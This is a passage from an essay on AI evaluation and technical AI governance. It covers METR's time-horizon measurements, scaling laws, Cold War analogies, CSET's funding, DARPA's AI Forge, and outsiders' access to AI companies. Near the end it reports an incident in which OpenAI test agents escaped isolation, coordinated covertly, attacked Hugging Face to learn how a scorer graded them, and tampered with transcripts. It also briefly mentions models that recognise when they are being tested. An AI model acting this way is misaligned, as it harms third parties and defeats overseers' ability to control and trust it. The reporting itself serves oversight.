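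A clean result can mean either that a model is safe or that it has learned to pass the test. Evaluators cannot tell which is true by running more tests of the same kind. They would need to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work, and only the developer can give them that evidence.

### From test scores to ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. They have clear instructions, a program can score the result, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which gave METR some reason to think that the trend it had measured would carry over to real work.

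Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their own employees' use of AI. Naam finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than in METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. That growth data covers only four months at one company, and employees, unlike METR's test subjects, choose which tasks to give a model. Even so, this kind of data comes closer than any test to showing what a score means in practice.

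METR has started to test messier work itself. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, while their coding continued to improve exponentially. These more realistic tasks need human judges rather than a program that marks each answer right or wrong, so the results are less precise, depend on the judges' taste, and will be harder for other evaluators to repeat.

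The same difficulty arises in measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development, which governments care about a great deal. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR reported on 5 November that scores on the company's index of test results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so METR warned that it might exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the same as a company's progress.

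### Calculating and measuring

Cold War scientists could often work out how a weapon would perform before anyone tested it. In a 1968 article in Scientific American, Hans Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin explained why attackers could fool a missile defense that worked above the atmosphere. Without air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can release many balloons and force the defenders to guess which object is the warhead. Any reader who knew some mechanics could check the argument without seeing secret data.

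Physics could also get a great deal out of very little evidence. In 1950 the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor published an estimate of the energy of the first nuclear explosion, using photographs that the American government had released. His method comes down to a short formula:

energy ≈ air density × radius^5 / time^2

In the photographs, the fireball had a radius of about 130 meters after 0.025 seconds. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic meter, these values give an energy of 7.4 × 10^13 joules, or about 18 kilotons of TNT. Later analyses put the yield between 21 and 25 kilotons.

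AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The developer of a model with 400 billion parameters can state its design exactly and still not know whether it will be able to find security flaws in a bank's software. The nearest thing to a theory is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's size and training data to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A well-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

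loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. Doubling both numbers takes four times the computing and lowers the loss to 1.80. An official cannot tell from these figures what the larger model can do that the smaller one cannot.

Scaling laws weaken the claim that each model is a complete surprise. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the share of certain short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, but said that some other abilities remained hard to forecast. However, the numbers in a scaling law come from measurements of smaller models and can change with the training method. Bethe and Garwin's readers already had all the mechanics they needed, whereas an outsider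 who knows only a new model's design cannot make a forecast like OpenAI's without results from smaller training runs.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success might fall exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would always be about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27. The comparison is rough because METR's figure comes from a curve that fits short tasks imperfectly. But earlier models also had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, and a constant risk would make them only about three times as long.

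Physics left important questions about weapons open too, so the contrast with AI evaluation is easy to overstate. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little, but it produced a large amount of extra fuel. Even with full access to classified information, they were wrong by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than the error ErnestScribbler considered possible in METR's time horizons.

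The accuracy of long-range missiles was also uncertain. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, and critics argued that small differences in gravity and other conditions might make them miss. Nobody could fly a realistic test toward the Soviet Union, so officials had to judge how far the Pacific results applied to the Arctic route. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they judge how far a score on tidy programming tasks applies to real work.

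Even in the Bravo case, theory helped limit the doubt, because physicists traced the error to a single reaction and could include it in their calculations for later bombs. When a model gets an unexpected score, evaluators can rarely find the cause in its design. They therefore have little basis for correcting their forecast of the next model and must measure it too. They need access to the model to do this, often before it goes on sale, whereas Taylor needed only published photographs.

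## Centers that combine technical and policy staff

A network tap requires engineers to design it and people who know how governments negotiate to get two governments to accept it. Harvard and Cornell each put both kinds of staff in one university unit. The clearest attempt to do the same for AI is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in Washington in 2019.

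CSET's founding funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The first grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. After inflation, that is about twice what the Ford Foundation's board set aside in 1973 for all its university programs. CSET planned to follow technology in other countries, write for officials, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs, which Doty had also wanted to do at Harvard.

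Jason Matheny, the first director, had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. His founding team included a former chief analytics officer from the Department of Homeland Security, a former CIA analyst of Chinese science who had also taught Chinese and Korean, and a law professor who had spent 15 years as an appeals judge.

### What CSET's staff do

By job title, the 49 resident staff on CSET's *Our Team* page in July 2026 divide as follows:

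| Type of role | Staff |
|---|---|
| Data science, surveys and software | 12 |
| Policy and subject analysis | 23 |
| Management, translation, communications and operations | 14 |

Only three of the 49 have engineering titles, two in software and one in machine learning. But titles don't capture all of the technical skill. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow counted as an analyst in the table, won a contest in attacking AI models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2024.

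CSET's study of Chinese military contracts shows how the groups work together. The People's Liberation Army publishes many of its tenders and awards. According to CSET's *Who We Are*, its data scientists gather and process such material in bulk, translators put important documents into English, and analysts interpret the results. The first paper from the contract dataset, published in September 2025, analyzed the winners of nearly 3,000 AI-related awards. A second series, begun in 2026, covers what the army wanted to buy.

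The winners included newer vendors as well as the traditional state-owned contractors. Two CSET analysts concluded in Foreign Policy that China's military and civilian companies were now cooperating, which had previously been only an aim. Public notices leave out purchases that the army keeps secret, and an award does not show whether the product worked. But the contracts let analysts see what the army paid for, in addition to the goals described in Chinese strategy documents.

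CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits the study with informing congressional oversight of chip exports to China. The chairman of the House committee on China gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the study.

Most of CSET's work is data analysis that helps officials understand a situation. Its researchers published over 80 pieces in 2024, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The four most widely read explained how language models work, how an American army corps adopted AI, how Chinese experts see AI in war, and how Huawei's chips tested US export controls. The data team maintains public tools, including an archive of AI laws and a map of the chip supply chain. The workforce team built a dataset on cybersecurity jobs from more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles.

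Much of this work is what Reuel and colleagues call ecosystem monitoring. It rarely produces something an inspector could attach to a data center. One project for 2026, a dataset of technical details on over 2,000 advanced semiconductors, comes closer. If it includes peak speeds, it would help people estimate training compute from hardware.

CSET tends to pay other organizations to build the technical tools it wants. Its grants program for technical research has funded OpenMined, the nonprofit that took part in the British government's pilot with Anthropic. CSET's money therefore supported one of the few verification methods that anyone has tried on a leading company's model.

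CSET clearly combines technical and policy staff, but in a different mix from the Cold War programs. Cornell and Princeton relied on physicists, whereas CSET's technical staff are mostly data experts, who are well suited to studying who is buying, hiring or publishing. Determining whether a power sensor could detect a hidden training run would require staff with other expertise.

### From one large funder to many small ones

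Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing the total to about $102 million. CSET expected the money to last until 2025. Dewey Murdick, then its director, said the funding let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." Jackson had welcomed Harvard's endowment in 1977 for much the same reason.

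But Harvard's endowment had no end date. Open Philanthropy had also warned in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left, because his leadership was a large part of its case for the grant. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy still gave the $38.9 million later that year.

CSET's donors changed in 2025. Only Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, the charitable arm of a company CSET writes about, gave $1 million or more that year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple gave less than $100,000 and Nvidia less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, is not listed as a donor under either name.

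CSET's *Funding Policy* gives donations in ranges, so other donors' giving can be compared only roughly with Open Philanthropy's. Only Open Philanthropy is listed above $10 million. Falls and Google.org each gave between $1 million and $10 million in all, and the eleven smaller donors gave at most $4.4 million between them. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged nearly $15 million a year over 2019–2025. For the other donors' combined total to match that yearly average, Falls and Google.org would have to have given over $10 million together, which is possible within their ranges.

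None of this proves that the founding funder turned CSET down. The 2025 list counts gifts made that year, and CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. The long agreement may also have ended on schedule. Either way, CSET now has to raise money continually, and some of the available grants are short. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of October 2024 gave it $275,000 for twelve months, not tied to a particular project. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant provided $250,000 over about fifteen months for meetings and research on how federal agencies could use generative AI. At the earlier average rate of nearly $15 million a year, each grant would have lasted CSET less than a week.

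Helen Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, according to the center's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She had been at CSET since its founding and had previously advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. CSET still called her interim in April 2026 but had made her executive director by July.

Of the seven features, long-term funding is the one CSET came close to having and then lost. For about six years it had the freedom that an endowment gives. Its affiliation with Georgetown University did not make the funding permanent, just as Cornell's promise to Ford had not secured permanent funding there.

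### Where the engineers work

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which has published several of the verification studies described above, is also part of a university. Robert Trager, a political scientist who studied how rival states bargain, helps direct it. Research posts at British universities often last only as long as the grants that fund them, so an engineer who takes one may have to look for another job within a few years.

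RAND, by contrast, earns most of its income from research contracts, largely with the US government, and can move an engineer from one project to the next. An engineer's job can therefore outlast any single grant, but only if clients keep commissioning work. Wallsten holds RAND up as a model. Matheny, who set up CSET, became RAND's president in 2022.

Other think tanks depend more on donations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started inside Oxford University and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. The Institute for Progress opened in Washington in 2022 and now has an affiliate, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which the former CSET researcher Saif Khan is launching. Its first large report estimates what would happen if exports of certain chipmaking machines to China stopped. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, China might then make about 1% as many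 AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Policy recommendations based on such forecasts require detailed knowledge of chip manufacturing.

The people who build measurement tools more often work at small technical nonprofits. METR employs its own engineers and is funded by donations. It has not charged AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification methods. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes outside audits of AI companies.

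These nonprofits can change direction quickly. METR, for example, could enlarge its task set when models became too capable for the old one, without considering whether the work would earn anyone a degree or a promotion. But nonprofits cannot award doctorates, and when an experienced engineer leaves, there may be no students to take over. Cold War programs trained people who could take up posts at other universities, at least while such posts existed. Former nonprofit staff mostly move to other nonprofits, the government or AI companies.

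Much technical AI governance work now requires engineers at one organization to collaborate with policy analysts at another. These collaborations can succeed, as the OpenMined grant did, but they give analysts fewer chances to tell engineers early on that no government would accept a particular device.

### Fellowships, posts and pay

Short programs are the usual way into the field. GovAI runs three-month fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. CSET's first summer internship, in 2024, lasted nine weeks and took students from historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. One intern said she would never have thought policy and computer science went together.

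Funders provide some fellowship money in small grants for each group of trainees. Open Philanthropy gave $709,567 to extend MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue, or about $71,000 each if all ten places were filled. MATS mainly serves alignment research, but people move between that field and technical AI governance.

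CSET has trained people mainly through ordinary jobs. By 2021, its former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford. Khan, for example, studied chips at CSET before most officials cared about them, then worked at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department under both President Biden and President Trump, where he helped put today's export controls in place. His career is evidence that a center can train people who later shape policy, and it is as strong as the case of Bonnie Jenkins, the former Harvard researcher who went to the State Department.

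Fewer people seem to get permanent academic posts in technical AI governance than in the Cold War programs. None of CSET's 49 resident staff has the title of professor, and its only listed faculty affiliate is not resident there. Established professors supervise technical AI governance research at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, but the field does not appear to have had anything like MacArthur's ten tenured positions. Anka Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford when she co-led the paper that defined the field.

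She still had one advantage over the young physicists von Hippel described, because computer scientists can present work on AI governance at their field's main conferences. At a leading AI conference in 2024, for example, two of CSET's data staff presented a paper on whether a shortage of computing power was what held AI researchers back. A young researcher can therefore do some of this work and still be seen by hiring committees as a computer scientist, though work on designing inspection procedures for a treaty is harder to publish at these conferences.

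Industry competes harder for technical staff than it did in the 1970s. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. Even so, one of them would about equal Open Philanthropy's total funding for CSET. Ordinary evaluators won't get offers that large, but the companies still pay evaluators and security engineers salaries that universities can seldom match.

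Khan told ChinaTalk that industry and foundations were "gobbling up lots of talent" but that think tanks still had plenty of room for useful research. A large foundation needs knowledgeable staff to choose its grants, so it can end up hiring researchers it might otherwise have funded.

### AI Forge

The US government could provide steadier support. In June 2026 it introduced AI Forge, a program to bring together universities, leading AI companies and security agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. University teams can apply for fast research projects and get access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which few universities could afford.

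DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out fifteen research problems in three areas. In shortened form:

| Understanding models | Controlling models | Resisting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior | Make a model recognize its limits and ask for help | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps | Record where each part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who learn from each attempt |
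| Generate reliable explanations automatically | Confine AI agents to permitted actions | Protect groups of agents when some turn hostile |
| Explain the plans and actions of AI agents | Correct an agent while it works | Protect models that keep learning from new data |
| Evaluate AI that does scientific research | Build tests that predict real performance | Develop credible tests of resistance to attack |

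The last row, evaluation science, covers problems that METR's work exposed, including scores that are weak evidence of performance on ordinary work and models that recognize when they are being tested. DARPA prefers to address these problems by interfering with the model during the test, for example by suddenly changing its environment, and by estimating the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. It also wants researchers to check whether the human and AI judges who score a model are reliable, which METR will need to know as it adopts tasks that a program cannot score.

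Most of the other problems are closer to alignment and security, since solving them would change how a model behaves or protect it from attack. Recording where each part of a system came from is a partial exception. Researchers would use cryptographic signatures and repeatable training to establish which system is running and what has changed since the last version. This resembles the hashed records in the verification schemes, but DARPA has in mind an American agency that wants to trust a product it has bought, whereas a rival state's inspectors would assume that the operator might be lying.

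The list includes no problems in compute accounting or hardware verification, such as counting a data center's computing, locating chips or confirming a declared workload. The omission is understandable, because in its 2025 AI Action Plan the government had called for a program on interpretability, control and robustness. But DARPA justifies AI Forge by pointing to problems that companies neglect because they offer no immediate commercial return, and treaty verification fits that description at least as well as anything on the list.

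DARPA also has the best precedent in Project Vela Uniform, its Cold War program for university seismologists. With AI Forge, the agency is again working with universities, this time to make AI dependable enough for American forces and agencies to use.

AI Forge also doesn't address the shortage of permanent posts. DARPA will revise its list of problems every six months during the program. That makes sense when models change so fast, but a university would hesitate to create a professorship around a list that changes so often.

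### People and money from nuclear work

Some people have moved from arms control to AI. Michael Sulmeyer, one of CSET's founding fellows, had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on keeping nuclear relations with Russia and China stable. He came to CSET from a Harvard project on cybersecurity rather than directly from arms control.

Rebecca Hersman moved more directly. She had led the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which did much of the dismantling work under the Nunn–Lugar program. By June 2026 she was a senior research scholar at GovAI, according to *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST had recruited her for a committee on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. The committee's other members included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and nuclear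 specialists from Stanford and MIT. Two CSET researchers joined the working groups.

Meetings like these bring together people from both fields to discuss whether states can safely use AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, 83 people attended one in Washington. Nuclear experts already know a great deal about this subject, but many would need to learn new technical skills to measure AI models or check data centers.

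IST's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* introduces the institute's newer Perry-Shultz Center for Technology and Strategic Stability, which offers some of that training. The center launched in September 2026, and its Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator gives mid-career security professionals practical lessons in AI. The program is too new for anyone to know how many participants will go on to work in technical AI governance.

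Older institutions are also taking up AI. Colin Kahl, another member of the IST committee, works at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, the present form of the university's Cold War arms control program. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) reports on an October 2026 podcast in which he and Amy Zegart, a Stanford expert on intelligence, discussed why advanced AI models need independent testing. One of the programs that Ford paid for in the 1970s therefore now contributes to the AI debate, although this contribution was a discussion rather than laboratory research.

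The funding has a much weaker link to the Cold War programs. CSET's list of past and present donors doesn't include Ford, MacArthur or the Carnegie Corporation, the three foundations that did the most for those programs. One of them could have given anonymously, but not a large amount, because CSET lists no anonymous donor above $200,000. Hewlett is a partial exception, since it supported nuclear security work for several years before it gave to CSET. Most of CSET's largest donors owe their wealth to technology companies. MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security in 2023, four years after CSET opened, so its departure cannot explain where the early AI money came from.

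Some Cold War ideas carried over to AI governance. When Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to CSET, it named arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes among the dangers that AI might create. It also cited Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who had argued that a country can become less safe while pursuing technological superiority. His argument is close to the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. Danzig later became a small donor to CSET.

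Technical AI governance arguably descends in part from the Cold War programs, mostly through policy specialists and their ideas. The engineers who build its tools tend to come from computer science, and its funding tends to come from technology fortunes. There is little evidence in these organizations that many physicists moved over from the older field.

### The case for short contracts

Long-term funding and permanent posts may not suit AI as well as they suited nuclear weapons, because technical knowledge of AI can go out of date faster. A physicist who learned how warheads and missiles worked in 1975 could use most of that knowledge for a whole career. A professor hired in 2020 for expertise in the AI tests of the day might since have had to replace most of what they taught. METR, which evaluates AI models, considered its enlarged set of test tasks nearly saturated within weeks of introducing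 it.

Short appointments also move people into government sooner. Khan recommends think tank work as preparation for public office, and his own career supports the advice. Fixed-term grants also help funders, who can stop paying for an organization that strays from its purpose. In 2019, Open Philanthropy thought its support for CSET might be premature, or even cause harm by encouraging governments to regulate AI too early. Given those doubts, endowing a permanent center would have been reckless.

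The strongest counterevidence also comes from CSET. Khan recalls that its early staff had plenty of time to work out ideas that officials might need later. CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips a year before the pandemic's shortages made semiconductors front-page news. Khan thinks daily AI news now leaves less room for such research, and he wants staff at his new center to look one to three years ahead.

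Even three years is too short for some verification hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters inside AI chips could take eight years to become common, and a twelve-month grant would cover only one of those years. Trust between inspectors and the engineers who design their devices may take just as long to build, and a new team would have to rebuild it.

A long-lasting center can meet both needs if most of its jobs are temporary. Harvard combined an endowment with temporary fellowships. An AI center with similar funding could hire evaluators for two or three years, choose new subjects with each round of hiring, and give a few engineers secure posts to work on the chips.

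## Access to secret information and freedom to criticize

An endowed post protects a scientist's salary but does not give access to what a government or company keeps secret. To judge a secret weapon or an unreleased AI model and tell the public their conclusions, outside experts need access to the evidence, independence from whoever holds it, and the right to publish.

Many people have either access to secret information or freedom to criticize, but not both. A safety researcher at an AI company can see unreleased models, but the company pays the researcher's salary and decides what outsiders may learn. A retired weapons designer no longer depends on the laboratory, but has lost the clearance to follow new work and must still keep the old secrets. A university physicist who did unclassified research for the Pentagon in the 1980s could publish the results, but saw nothing secret and needed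 the next grant. Donald Hicks, then about to become undersecretary of defense, told senators in 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in funding even basic research by people who openly rejected the department's aims, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

### Consultants with university salaries

During the Cold War, the American government held the secret information and gave university scientists access to it because it needed their help. Hans Bethe consulted for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos while Cornell paid his salary. From 1960, a group made up mainly of physicists, called JASON, spent its summers on technical problems of national security, and its members returned to their universities in the fall. One of its projects was an electronic barrier to detect troops moving from North to South Vietnam.

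JASON members had access to secret information but no right to publish it. They had a good deal of independence because they still had their jobs as professors if their advice annoyed the Pentagon.

Advisers who had seen secret information could still criticize a policy in public if they kept to public facts, as Bethe and Garwin did when they explained how balloons would fool a missile defense. In April 1969 Bethe spoke against President Nixon's planned missile defense, Safeguard, to nearly 3,000 physicists, spouses and friends in Washington. Of the 1,216 people who filled in a questionnaire that evening, 76% opposed the system. Former presidential science advisers also criticized it in Congress, and one senator said he could not find one who wanted it deployed, according to a book published by the National Academies. Listeners knew that these advisers had seen secret information, though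 they could not check it themselves.

Franklin Long, the chemist who later founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program, lost the chance to direct the National Science Foundation in April 1969 because of his views on missile defense. In a December 1968 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he had questioned whether missile defenses would work. The White House asked him in late February to consider the job. According to Physics Today's *Budget Cuts Hurt Many* (1969), he arrived in Washington on 11 April for an appointment with Nixon and learned that his views had become an obstacle. A week later, Nixon told reporters that appointing a man who disagreed with him on such a major matter "would be misunderstood."

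The foundation's governing board protested, and two weeks later Nixon publicly reversed himself and offered Long the job again. Long turned it down. He had lost a powerful position, but he was still a vice-president of Cornell, and he started the Peace Studies Program the next year.

Other scientists may have lost more in the long run. Nixon later dismantled the system of presidential science advice, and the dissertation *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* attributes this to the public disaffection of leading scientists. The National Academies' book calls it simplistic to blame the missile dispute, because hostility had long been building. On either account, a government that disliked its advisers' criticism could stop asking for their advice.

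### The 1987 study of laser weapons

The American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, gained access to secret information and still published its findings. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", planned to destroy missiles in flight with directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. That November the APS council authorized a study of these weapons, hoping that the study group could see classified information. A senior Pentagon official endorsed the idea and wrote that such a study could help unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims.

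The group had 15 members, five of them from military institutions or defense laboratories. The president's science adviser offered to try to arrange federal money, but the study used none. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest, according to Physics Today.

Publishing the result took seven months of argument. In September 1986 the group gave SDI officials a text of over 800 pages that it believed contained no secrets. In December the officials replied that about half of it was classified. The two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph, and the physicists replaced many of the disputed passages with their own calculations or with references to published work. In March the officials sent back a version that the group rejected because the cuts affected the core of the study. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report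 on directed-energy weapons*, further negotiation restored some of the cut material, and the society released the study on 23 April 1987.

The conclusions were bad for the program. Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and the other members estimated in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Chemical lasers, the closest to the goal, had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed at least 20 megawatts. Excimer lasers fell short by a factor of 10,000. Even in the best case, learning whether such weapons could be effective would take a decade or more of intensive research.

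George Pake, who led the society's review of the study, acknowledged that the censors had removed details of how an attacker might defeat the defenses. But he could assure readers that no existing secret information would overturn the basic conclusions, which Bethe and Garwin could not have done in an article based on public facts. Access also had limits, and Pake wrote that the group could not realistically have judged how well officials were running the research program, because so much of it was secret and it covered so many activities.

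Supporters of SDI disputed the study. Los Alamos published a 70-page paper by one of its physicists, Gregory Canavan, the following month, and Physics Today later printed an exchange, *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). In *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, Park (1987) accused groups promoting SDI of trying to discredit the study. Park was the society's director of public affairs, so he was not a neutral party. Still, both sides were now arguing over a published technical study that Congress could read.

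### How evaluators get into AI companies

Companies hold the secrets about advanced AI, and until recently outsiders could see them only by contract or invitation. An evaluator needs neither to study a model whose developer has published its weights. METR studied the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen this way in 2025, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels that evaluation "No company involvement". METR was independent and free to publish, but it could not see how the developers trained the models or used them internally.

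Invited reviewers can see much more. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it saw an unredacted internal critique and raw test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm some assumptions behind the assessment, but could not publish the answers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

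METR has criticized a company that gave it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argued that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

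In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

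OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, one of which OpenAI had added. Most of them concerned what the agents did, what they were thinking, and whether they tried to conceal it. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

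Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It had planned to host them for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth. Both return visits considerably changed their understanding of the incident.

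They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, and they went ahead although they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The test itself pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, because the prescribed method could not beat some of the targets (30–40%, by its designers' estimate).

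The investigators could not use the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. To check whether their data was complete, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but believed they had records of only a little over 90% of it, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. Tracing messages was a sensible way to test whether the transcripts matched the message board data, but OpenAI had supplied both datasets, and the test could not rule out that something was missing from both.

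The agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts. The changes that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small and obvious, but a skillful change would have been harder to spot. There was too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it. That model had run some of the agents in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them.

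OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could state whether OpenAI had cut anything important, and they reported one such cut, about how the main model had been trained and used. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on their draft, but readers cannot tell how much those changes mattered.

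The investigation fell short of METR's standard. For a thorough inquiry, METR wants investigators to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted AI companies to grant the kind of access and editorial freedom that American plane crash investigators have, and suggested legislation if the companies refused.

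### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge for one organization, METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff members had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or, as a rule, the design of the models, because METR also works for rival companies. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require METR to remove a few kinds of information specified in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

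Other evaluators get less access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio therefore has some access and its own organization, but it cannot publish freely.

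OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Each has a particular subject. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish.

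Apollo has published its terms in some detail. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

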